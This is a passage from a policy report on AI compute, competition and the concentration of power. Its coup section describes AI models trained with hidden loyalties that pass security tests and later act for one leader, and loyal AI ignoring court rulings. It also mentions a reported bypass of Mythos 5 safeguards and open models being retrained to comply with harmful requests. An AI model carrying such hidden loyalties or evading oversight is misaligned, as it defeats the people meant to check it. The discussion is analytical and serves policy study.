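Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's review, describes the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain. The most restrictive of the three partnerships has since loosened. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025 and its right to match other companies' offers that October. Anthropic now sells its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These changes give OpenAI and Anthropic more freedom, but they may not help smaller developers, because the two companies can now buy up scarce chips from more suppliers.

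### Refusing Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025, Anthropic, which already refused customers in China, stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) applies the ban to any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or another unsupported country. A retailer in Singapore would lose access if a Beijing company owned 60% of it.

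Anthropic's main argument is about security. It says that China's government can force companies to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, whatever their employees want. In the same announcement, Anthropic also gives a commercial reason, warning that such companies could use Anthropic's models to advance their own AI and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies.

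The ban probably cost Anthropic money. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports that it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, when the company was earning about $5 billion a year. Anthropic's willingness to lose sales is some evidence that its security concerns are sincere, but it isn't conclusive, because a company may also turn away a customer that could use its product to build a competing one.

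The breadth of the ban makes its purpose harder to judge. It applies equally to a restaurant chain and a defence contractor, and it includes no conditions for restoring access, such as new inspections or a different use of the model. Anthropic could reply that Beijing can pressure any company, and American chip controls also apply to companies based on where they are headquartered. But if the danger comes from the Chinese state itself, the ban could last as long as the rivalry.

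### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is legal and common when a developer does it with its own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek a year earlier.

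| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding and operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers and avoiding censored topics |

Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to it within a day.

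The safety argument is that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping people develop a biological weapon. Outsiders could check for this by giving the same dangerous requests to Claude and the Chinese models, but Anthropic's post reports no such test. The companies have an equally clear commercial interest in restricting access. Distillation lets a competitor acquire abilities for a fraction of what they cost to develop, and American developers' terms of service generally forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, even if the customer is American and careful about safety.

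The FTC found that a cloud company planned to train on its partner's outputs. An investor with a contract may be allowed to do this, while a competitor using false accounts is not. Fraud is a good reason to object to the false accounts, but it is separate from the risk of weapons. According to Fortune (2026), the dispute is partly about where standard industry practice begins.

Anthropic also argues that the rapid progress of these developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If so, their success would not show that chip controls, which Anthropic supports, have failed. The number of exchanges isn't enough to test this claim, because their effect would depend on the stage of training. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), all 16 million would come to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text Meta used to train Llama 3. That would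 hardly matter in the first stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of ordinary text, but it could matter a great deal later, when developers use much smaller sets of good examples to teach reasoning and coding. To measure the effect, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the exchanges, and only the Chinese developers could do that.

### Cyber models for selected partners

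In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, so a general release could have helped attackers as much as defenders. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations for the security of open-source software.

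The danger was specific, and a delay gave defenders time to repair their software. But early access was also valuable. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and a small competitor without access would have had to find the same flaws more slowly. The developer Simon Willison thought the flaws might justify a huge industry-wide effort, but he called the limited release bad news for people outside the group. A restricted model is also harder for competitors to distil.

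Anthropic's next step supports the safety explanation. It released public versions, called Claude Fable, that block or limit help in risky areas. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. On a test of scientific research tasks, the public version scored 74.6% and the restricted one 75.3%, so the public seems to lose little outside the risky areas. Security teams and biologists can apply for the fuller version. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to keep its best model from competitors, it would have had little reason to sell almost all of that model's abilities to everyone.

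Competition also limits how much either company can exclude, because a security firm that one turns down can apply to the other. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work for approved users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI was opening its programme to thousands of people and organisations, in direct competition with Glasswing. A more capable version followed in May, again as a limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

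Outsiders can partly check whether a company's restrictions are justified. OpenAI gave American and British government institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so they could test its abilities and safeguards. Such tests can confirm that a model is dangerous, but the companies choose which applicants to trust, and the tests don't show whether they chose fairly.

A company's restrictions can also fail to satisfy its own government. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the Commerce Department ordered it to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, says the order reportedly followed an Amazon report of a way around the safeguards on Mythos 5, which raised White House concerns about China. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government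 had relaxed the controls.

There is no public evidence that Amazon wanted the shutdown, though it reportedly played a role. Amazon builds competing models, which gave it a possible motive to hurt Anthropic through the government. But it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells it computing power, so it stood to lose from the shutdown. Still, the episode shows how much harm a competitor could do by reporting a real flaw to officials already nervous about China.

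### The safety bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. People often suspect large companies of wanting strict licensing because it would keep small competitors out, as in the example of the $50 million licence. But critics of this draft complained that it was too weak.

Anthropic's draft bill has been compared with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Both would require independent evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risks. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal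 think tank, expects that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

The draft would also make it hard for the government to block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, lists the conditions:

- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
- It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
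- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court, and no other agency may suspend a model.

Under the draft, the court would have to consider the harm that banning a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", points out that it does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override some state laws on AI safety, but not state laws on child safety or civil rights.

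This doesn't fit the theory of raising rivals' costs well. Cheap audits would burden small developers less than strict audits would, and every developer would benefit from the limits on the government's power. Hashim's explanation is that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from an executive branch that had already targeted it. The June order makes this plausible. If the draft had been law, Commerce might have had to go to court first, depending on whether judges treated export controls on a model as a way of blocking it.

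The draft also shows that a rule can seem to pass the tests for a sincere safety measure and still be weak. It would require Anthropic to admit evaluators, and require them to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. It also names specific dangers, but a narrow list limits what the government can act on. An outside check does little if the company can choose the least demanding evaluator. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape control, and AI that automates AI research.

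Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, admitted that the wording on state laws in the company's draft bill was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Cimino said the draft turned existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it is asking for. On 7 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the text and that his team had gone further than it was supposed to, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

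### Rivalry with China as an argument for company policy

American AI companies often cite competition from China when they make requests of the government. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted work. It also asked for relief from state AI laws. Both policies would have saved OpenAI money regardless of competition from China.

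Anthropic's position is different because it asks for restrictions as well as freedoms. But the chip controls it supports restrict its Chinese competitors and don't limit its own models. Support for limits that also slowed Anthropic down would be a better sign of sincerity. Amodei has published an essay on pacing the development of frontier AI, but Cimino said in October that the company was still working out whether the essay's ideas could become policy.

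The argument can also affect the rivalry it describes. When Anthropic banned Chinese-owned customers, it wrote that powerful AI should "serve US and allied strategic interests". Chinese military analysts already treated American companies' AI as part of American state power, and this statement gives them good reason to continue.

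## Could control of computing power be used against opponents at home?

A government or an AI company could also turn its power against opponents in its own country. Nobody is known to have used AI to seize power. But in 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic after a disagreement over how the armed forces could use its models. Some legislators and citizens are trying to stop the leading companies from building more powerful AI.

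### Why a coup needs so many people

A coup is an illegal seizure of power by a small group, and it has always required the cooperation of many other people. In August 1991, Communist hardliners detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament were reluctant to use force, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours.

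*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader would no longer need their consent. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, discusses the argument at length in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

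AI could make a plot easier to keep secret even if it replaced only some of the people involved. Suppose a plot needs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep quiet is under 1%. If AI cuts the number to 50, the chance rises to about 60%, and with ten people it is about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real plotters influence one another. Copies of a single AI model would behave even more alike because they share the same training, so they would probably all refuse an illegal order or all obey it.

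### How concentrated computing power adds to the risk

Davidson and his co-authors name three risk factors: AI loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to very strong capabilities.

A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law. In the earlier example, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could run enough AI workers to replace about 420,000 employees. The US government has about two million civilian employees, so replacing them all would take the computing power of roughly five such developers. When a few companies own most of the chips, a leader would need to persuade or coerce only those companies to get it.

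Whoever trains an AI could give it a hidden loyalty. A company's head, for example, could have a model trained to seem to serve its users while secretly serving one person. Davidson and his co-authors describe military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. A tampered model that helped build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them. The tampering might need little compute, but training a frontier model needs so much that few companies can do it, so one tampered model could end up in ministries, banks and the army at the same time.

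Exclusive access depends most directly on compute, because whoever controls the chips decides how many copies of an unreleased model to run and what they work on. If an executive secretly diverted 1% of that developer's AI workers, they could do the work of about 4,200 skilled employees, and they would not necessarily report the diversion to a journalist or a prosecutor. Records of who uses the chips could reveal it if someone outside the executive's control reads them.

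### What could stop an AI-enabled coup

Courts can order a government to stop using computing power against its opponents. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back. But courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and AI systems loyal to one leader might ignore those rulings.

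Competition among AI companies protects a country better against a company that tries to seize power than against a government that does. Several companies have models of similar ability, and none used more than about 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. An executive who tried to seize power would therefore face rivals with comparable AI. But a government can choose the supplier that accepts its terms, or use several at once.

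AI also controls little physical force so far. Nearly all soldiers and police officers are people, and a company could not defend its data centres against them. This is less reassuring if the plotter is a president, who already commands an army and would need AI only to replace soldiers who refuse orders.

Automating a government or an army would probably take years, which would give legislators time to react. Each step might look like ordinary cost-cutting, though, so there may never be an obvious moment to object. Exclusive access to a much stronger model could come faster, because one company could have the model before outsiders knew it existed.

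The plotters would also have to trust their AI. If it had replaced most of the people around them, few would be left to stop it should it turn out to have aims of its own. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would make a reckless one more dangerous to everyone.

These obstacles make a coup carried out mainly by today's AI systems unlikely. The obstacles will weaken as armed forces buy autonomous weapons and governments automate their offices. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want auditors to check models for hidden loyalties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

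### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments own little AI compute, so a leader who wanted to misuse AI would probably need a company's help. The company could refuse, as soldiers sometimes have. The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department showed what can happen to a company that refuses, though it was about military contracts rather than a coup.

The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude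 to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Those limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen the amount of surveillance that AI would make possible. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

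On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the handover. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

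Hegseth's boycott order could have cut off Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic rents nearly all its chips, mainly from Amazon and Google, and both companies sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of their largest customers. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this part of the order.

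Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said it had suggested that the department call in real time to request exceptions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and warned that the company could hide harmful changes in its models. Amodei had already said publicly on 26 February, when he refused the department's terms, that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had also said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

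Michael's complaint about the phone calls is reasonable. A commander can't wait for a supplier's permission during a battle, and voters can't remove a company's executives. But these are reasons to buy from another supplier, which the department was free to do. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. One company's refusal therefore does little to limit a government unless competing companies also refuse.

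### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
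| Early ruling | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

In the California case, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It had also denied the company a chance to respond before acting. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this to mean covert tampering, not an open disagreement about a contract.

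The government had little evidence of a security risk. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who wrote it after the government had announced two of the three measures against Anthropic. Anthropic showed that it could not reach or alter its models once they were running on the department's systems, and that the department tested each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

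The government's behaviour also undercut its case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

Michael's worry about hidden changes is plausible. Davidson and his co-authors describe the same danger and think a tampered model might pass its tests. But the worry applies to every supplier of such models, so it doesn't explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

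The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the government. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges in April weighed a limited financial loss for one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The American campaign against Iran had begun the day after Trump's order.

At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could decline to buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court upheld the blacklisting in September. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses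 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

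For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it. Lin ruled against the wider boycott and the government-wide ban, though a higher court could still overturn her decision. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael said after the ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk. He was right, because her decision did not affect the designation that is before the D.C. Circuit.

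The courts protected Anthropic, but slowly. It waited 27 days for an order suspending the measures and six months for a judgment. Before the first order, more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A smaller company might not have survived the wait, especially if it had lost its chips.

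Trade associations told Lin that the dispute had made their members fear similar treatment, and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court. Such fears could make companies less willing to refuse a government's demands, which would weaken one of the checks on an AI-enabled coup.

### How a government could take control of computing power

A government could also control a company by forcing it to work for the government, as Hegseth threatened to do to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. Lin noted that the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the label treated it as a threat. Several American laws might let a government direct or take over data centres, though Congress wrote most of them with factories and telephone lines in mind.

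| Power | What the government could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Put its orders ahead of other customers', allocate facilities and demand information | The purpose must be national defence |
| Military Selective Service Act | Take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order | It must pay fairly, and no president has tried this with a data centre |
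| Communications Act (1934) | Control or close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war | Data centres may not count as such facilities |
| Export controls | Restrict foreign access to chips and models, even inside the United States | The restriction must concern foreign countries or people |
| Eminent domain | Take private property for public use | It needs Congress's authority and must pay fair compensation |

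The Defense Production Act is probably the most practical of these. Suppose a cloud company has a million H100-equivalents and the government places a priority order for 300,000 of them. The company would have to serve that order first and divide the other 700,000 among its remaining customers. The government would gain the use of nearly a third of the company's computing power without owning the chips.

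It is much less clear whether the Act could force a company to train a different model or give up its terms of use. If it could, the president could override a company's refusal to support mass surveillance by signing an order. The 1952 steel case suggests that judges would look closely at whether Congress had granted such a power.

The Act can also help a government find out what companies are doing. In 2023, President Biden used it to require developers to report their largest training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Such reports could help reveal a secret project inside a company, but they would also help a president identify what to seize.

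Export controls can also affect American customers, who lost access to two Anthropic models after the Commerce Department's order of June 2026.

China's government faces fewer legal obstacles. In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised the country's financial regulators. Ten days later, the authorities halted a share sale by Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group that would have been the largest in history. Alibaba is also one of China's main cloud companies, so other owners of computing power probably learned not to argue with the government in public.

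### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to stop anyone from building superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

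The bill defines superintelligence broadly enough to include AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government, so the bill directly addresses one form of AI-enabled coup.

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies support it. One, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These employees' companies would have to stop work under the bill, so their support is some evidence that it is about more than commercial rivalry.

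The bill could also create a new concentration of power. Developers would need the agency's approval to release advanced models, and a president who disliked a company might press the agency to refuse. The order against Anthropic makes this risk easy to imagine. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring written reasons for each refusal, setting deadlines and giving companies a quick appeal to a court.

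### The lawsuit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

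California's unfair competition law lets courts forbid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the plaintiffs can seek a court order before a disaster instead of claiming damages afterwards. But private plaintiffs must show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test if it diverted staff time to counter the practice. Even then, a judge may decide that legislators should be the ones to halt a whole line of research. The companies' warnings help to show that the danger is serious, but not necessarily that building the models breaks the law.

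### Lawful limits and reprisals

A government action against a powerful company can be legitimate even if it hurts the company or singles it out. It matters more whether officials are applying a rule that already existed, whether they can support their claims, and whether the company can answer them before an independent judge. In 1911, for example, after both sides had presented their evidence, the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil under a competition law that Congress had passed 21 years earlier.

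By these standards, the non-profits' lawsuit and the Sanders and Casar bill are legitimate ways to limit concentrated power, whether or not they are good policy. The companies can defend themselves in court, and the bill would apply to every developer, including those on good terms with the president.

The measures against Anthropic are harder to defend. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before the department had written down its reasons. Hegseth also tried to stop private companies from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military. The narrower decision to keep Claude out of military systems is more like a customer's ordinary choice of supplier, which may be why it has done better in court.

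There is no public evidence that a competitor arranged the blacklisting, although OpenAI gained a contract. Competitors could still benefit from lawful action. An order against the five companies in the San Francisco case would leave Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer free to continue. A law like the one Sanders and Casar propose would at least apply to all developers in the United States.

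## Would spreading access to advanced AI make the world safer?

Sharing advanced AI more widely might prevent a few governments and companies from using it to dominate everyone else. Supporters of wider access have several different measures in mind, which address different fears. A developer can let other people use its model, or publish the weights so that anyone with enough chips can run it. A country can build its own computing capacity, or gain a say in what others do with theirs.

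| What others gain | The fear it addresses | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Missing out on AI's benefits | Protection against higher prices, monitoring or a sudden cut-off |
| The model's weights | Losing access in a dispute | Newer models, and enough chips to run many copies |
| Compute of their own | Depending on another country's data centres | A secure supply of new chips |
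| A say in decisions | Someone else using AI against them | A way to stop the owner of the chips from ignoring them |

A hospital may only need access to a good model. A defence ministry would want the weights on its own machines, because it would worry more about a cut-off like the one in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended two models for all its customers.

Open weights do little to protect a country that fears a rival's military dominance. Dario Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or impose extreme repression. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) considers it irrelevant to that danger whether the government publishes its weights. He also denies that Anthropic ever sought a ban on open-weight models, and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

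Having a model's weights isn't enough to compete in developing advanced AI either. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that smaller laboratories can't use today's open models to automate AI research, because that also takes a huge amount of compute. The writer works for a company that runs such models for customers, but the argument is consistent with what happened to Moonshot in July, when it had a good model but too few chips to serve it.

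### The case for wider access

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power (MIT Technology Review, cited in *Media Monitor*, 2026). If many organisations can run a capable model, no single supplier can decide who gets to use one. Outside researchers can also examine an open model for faults that its developer missed or hid.

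Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more selective case in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as better ventilation against epidemics and software that is harder to hack. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped it keep a decentralised government. Where attack is easy, people tend to need the protection of someone powerful. Buterin also polled his Twitter followers, who are not representative of the public. In all nine polls, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in highly advanced AI to a monopoly, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body.

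Buterin argues for spreading defensive tools, but AI is often useful for both defence and attack. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps whichever side acts on them first, whether by fixing them or exploiting them.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend wider access for a different reason. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares non-proliferation, which limits who has a dangerous technology, with resilience, which limits the damage it can do. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so they would rely more on defences at the receiving end, such as email filters. They expect restrictions on models to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They also argue that restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, and that a society relying on restrictions might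 have little other protection when those restrictions failed.

Sharing might also give rivals less reason to attack. In the earlier example of a preventive war, the rising side's chance of winning could grow from 0.3 to 0.9. When war lowered the declining side's payoff by 0.1, it attacked if it thought this shift was more likely than not. If sharing held the rising side's later chance to 0.5, the declining side would get 1.4 from waiting and 1.3 from attacking, so it would keep the peace even if it were certain of the shift. But the rising side would have to give up much of the advantage it hoped for.

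### When a small group can do great harm

The main argument against wider access is that some people who gain it will misuse it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been harmless or mixed blessings, but one might be black, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from metal, glass and an electric current. Deterrence would not have been enough, because a few people would have used the bomb whatever happened to them afterwards.

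Even if only one person in ten million would commit mass murder given the means, there would be about 800 such people in the world. Most of them currently lack the skill to do it. An AI model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would remove part of that protection.

Bostrom thinks a civilisation in this position might need very effective policing, with close surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global governance. He acknowledges that a tyrant could use these powers. He also describes a vulnerability that comes from strong states, where a new weapon gives each side a reason to strike first. Keeping AI from small groups would not reduce that risk.

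A company that runs its own model can screen requests and close accounts, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. *Media Monitor* reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after the weights are published, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

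Whether defenders gain as much as attackers from a new tool depends on how fast they can act. A software company may fix a flaw within days, but a hospital with old equipment might take a year to install the fix. A new vaccine takes months to develop and manufacture, and the disease spreads in the meantime. The case for openness is therefore stronger for software security than for biology.

### Can a developer publish the weights without the danger?

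Moonshot tried to do this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's hacking ability kept rising during development. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice problems. It removed both before the release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

To measure the effect, Moonshot compared this model with a version trained without the removal. In the test, a model gets a program's source code, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chooses. The table gives Moonshot's results, which Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

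| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so Moonshot published a hacking tool that was weaker than it could have been but still far stronger than its previous one.

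Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute confirmed that Kimi K3.1 Pro was strong at hacking. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, a June 2026 model that Anthropic offered only under restrictions. The two models did about equally well on three new simulated computer networks, although neither completed the hardest one. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

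Removing data may work better for other dangers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without certain biology texts resisted attempts to put the knowledge back, through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training. Making a pathogen requires specialised facts that a developer can leave out, whereas hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which a developer of coding models wants to keep. Moonshot also started from K3, which had already learned a good deal before the removal. Even a model that lacks dangerous knowledge might use it if someone supplied the right documents.

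Moonshot defends the release by arguing that open models help people secure old software that rarely gets attention. It also aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This rule does limit what Moonshot can publish, but each time closed models become more dangerous, it allows Moonshot to publish more dangerous models too.

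Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Better American models might win over businesses, but a criminal could still choose the least safe model available.

China's government also worries about misuse. AsiaOne reports that a week before the Kimi release, the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Washington and Beijing may therefore share an interest in keeping the most dangerous tools away from small groups, even though each fears the other.

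The Kimi release supports part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 kept that level of hacking ability from the public for only about five months. But a society that relied on resilience alone would have had less warning.

### More competitors, fewer precautions

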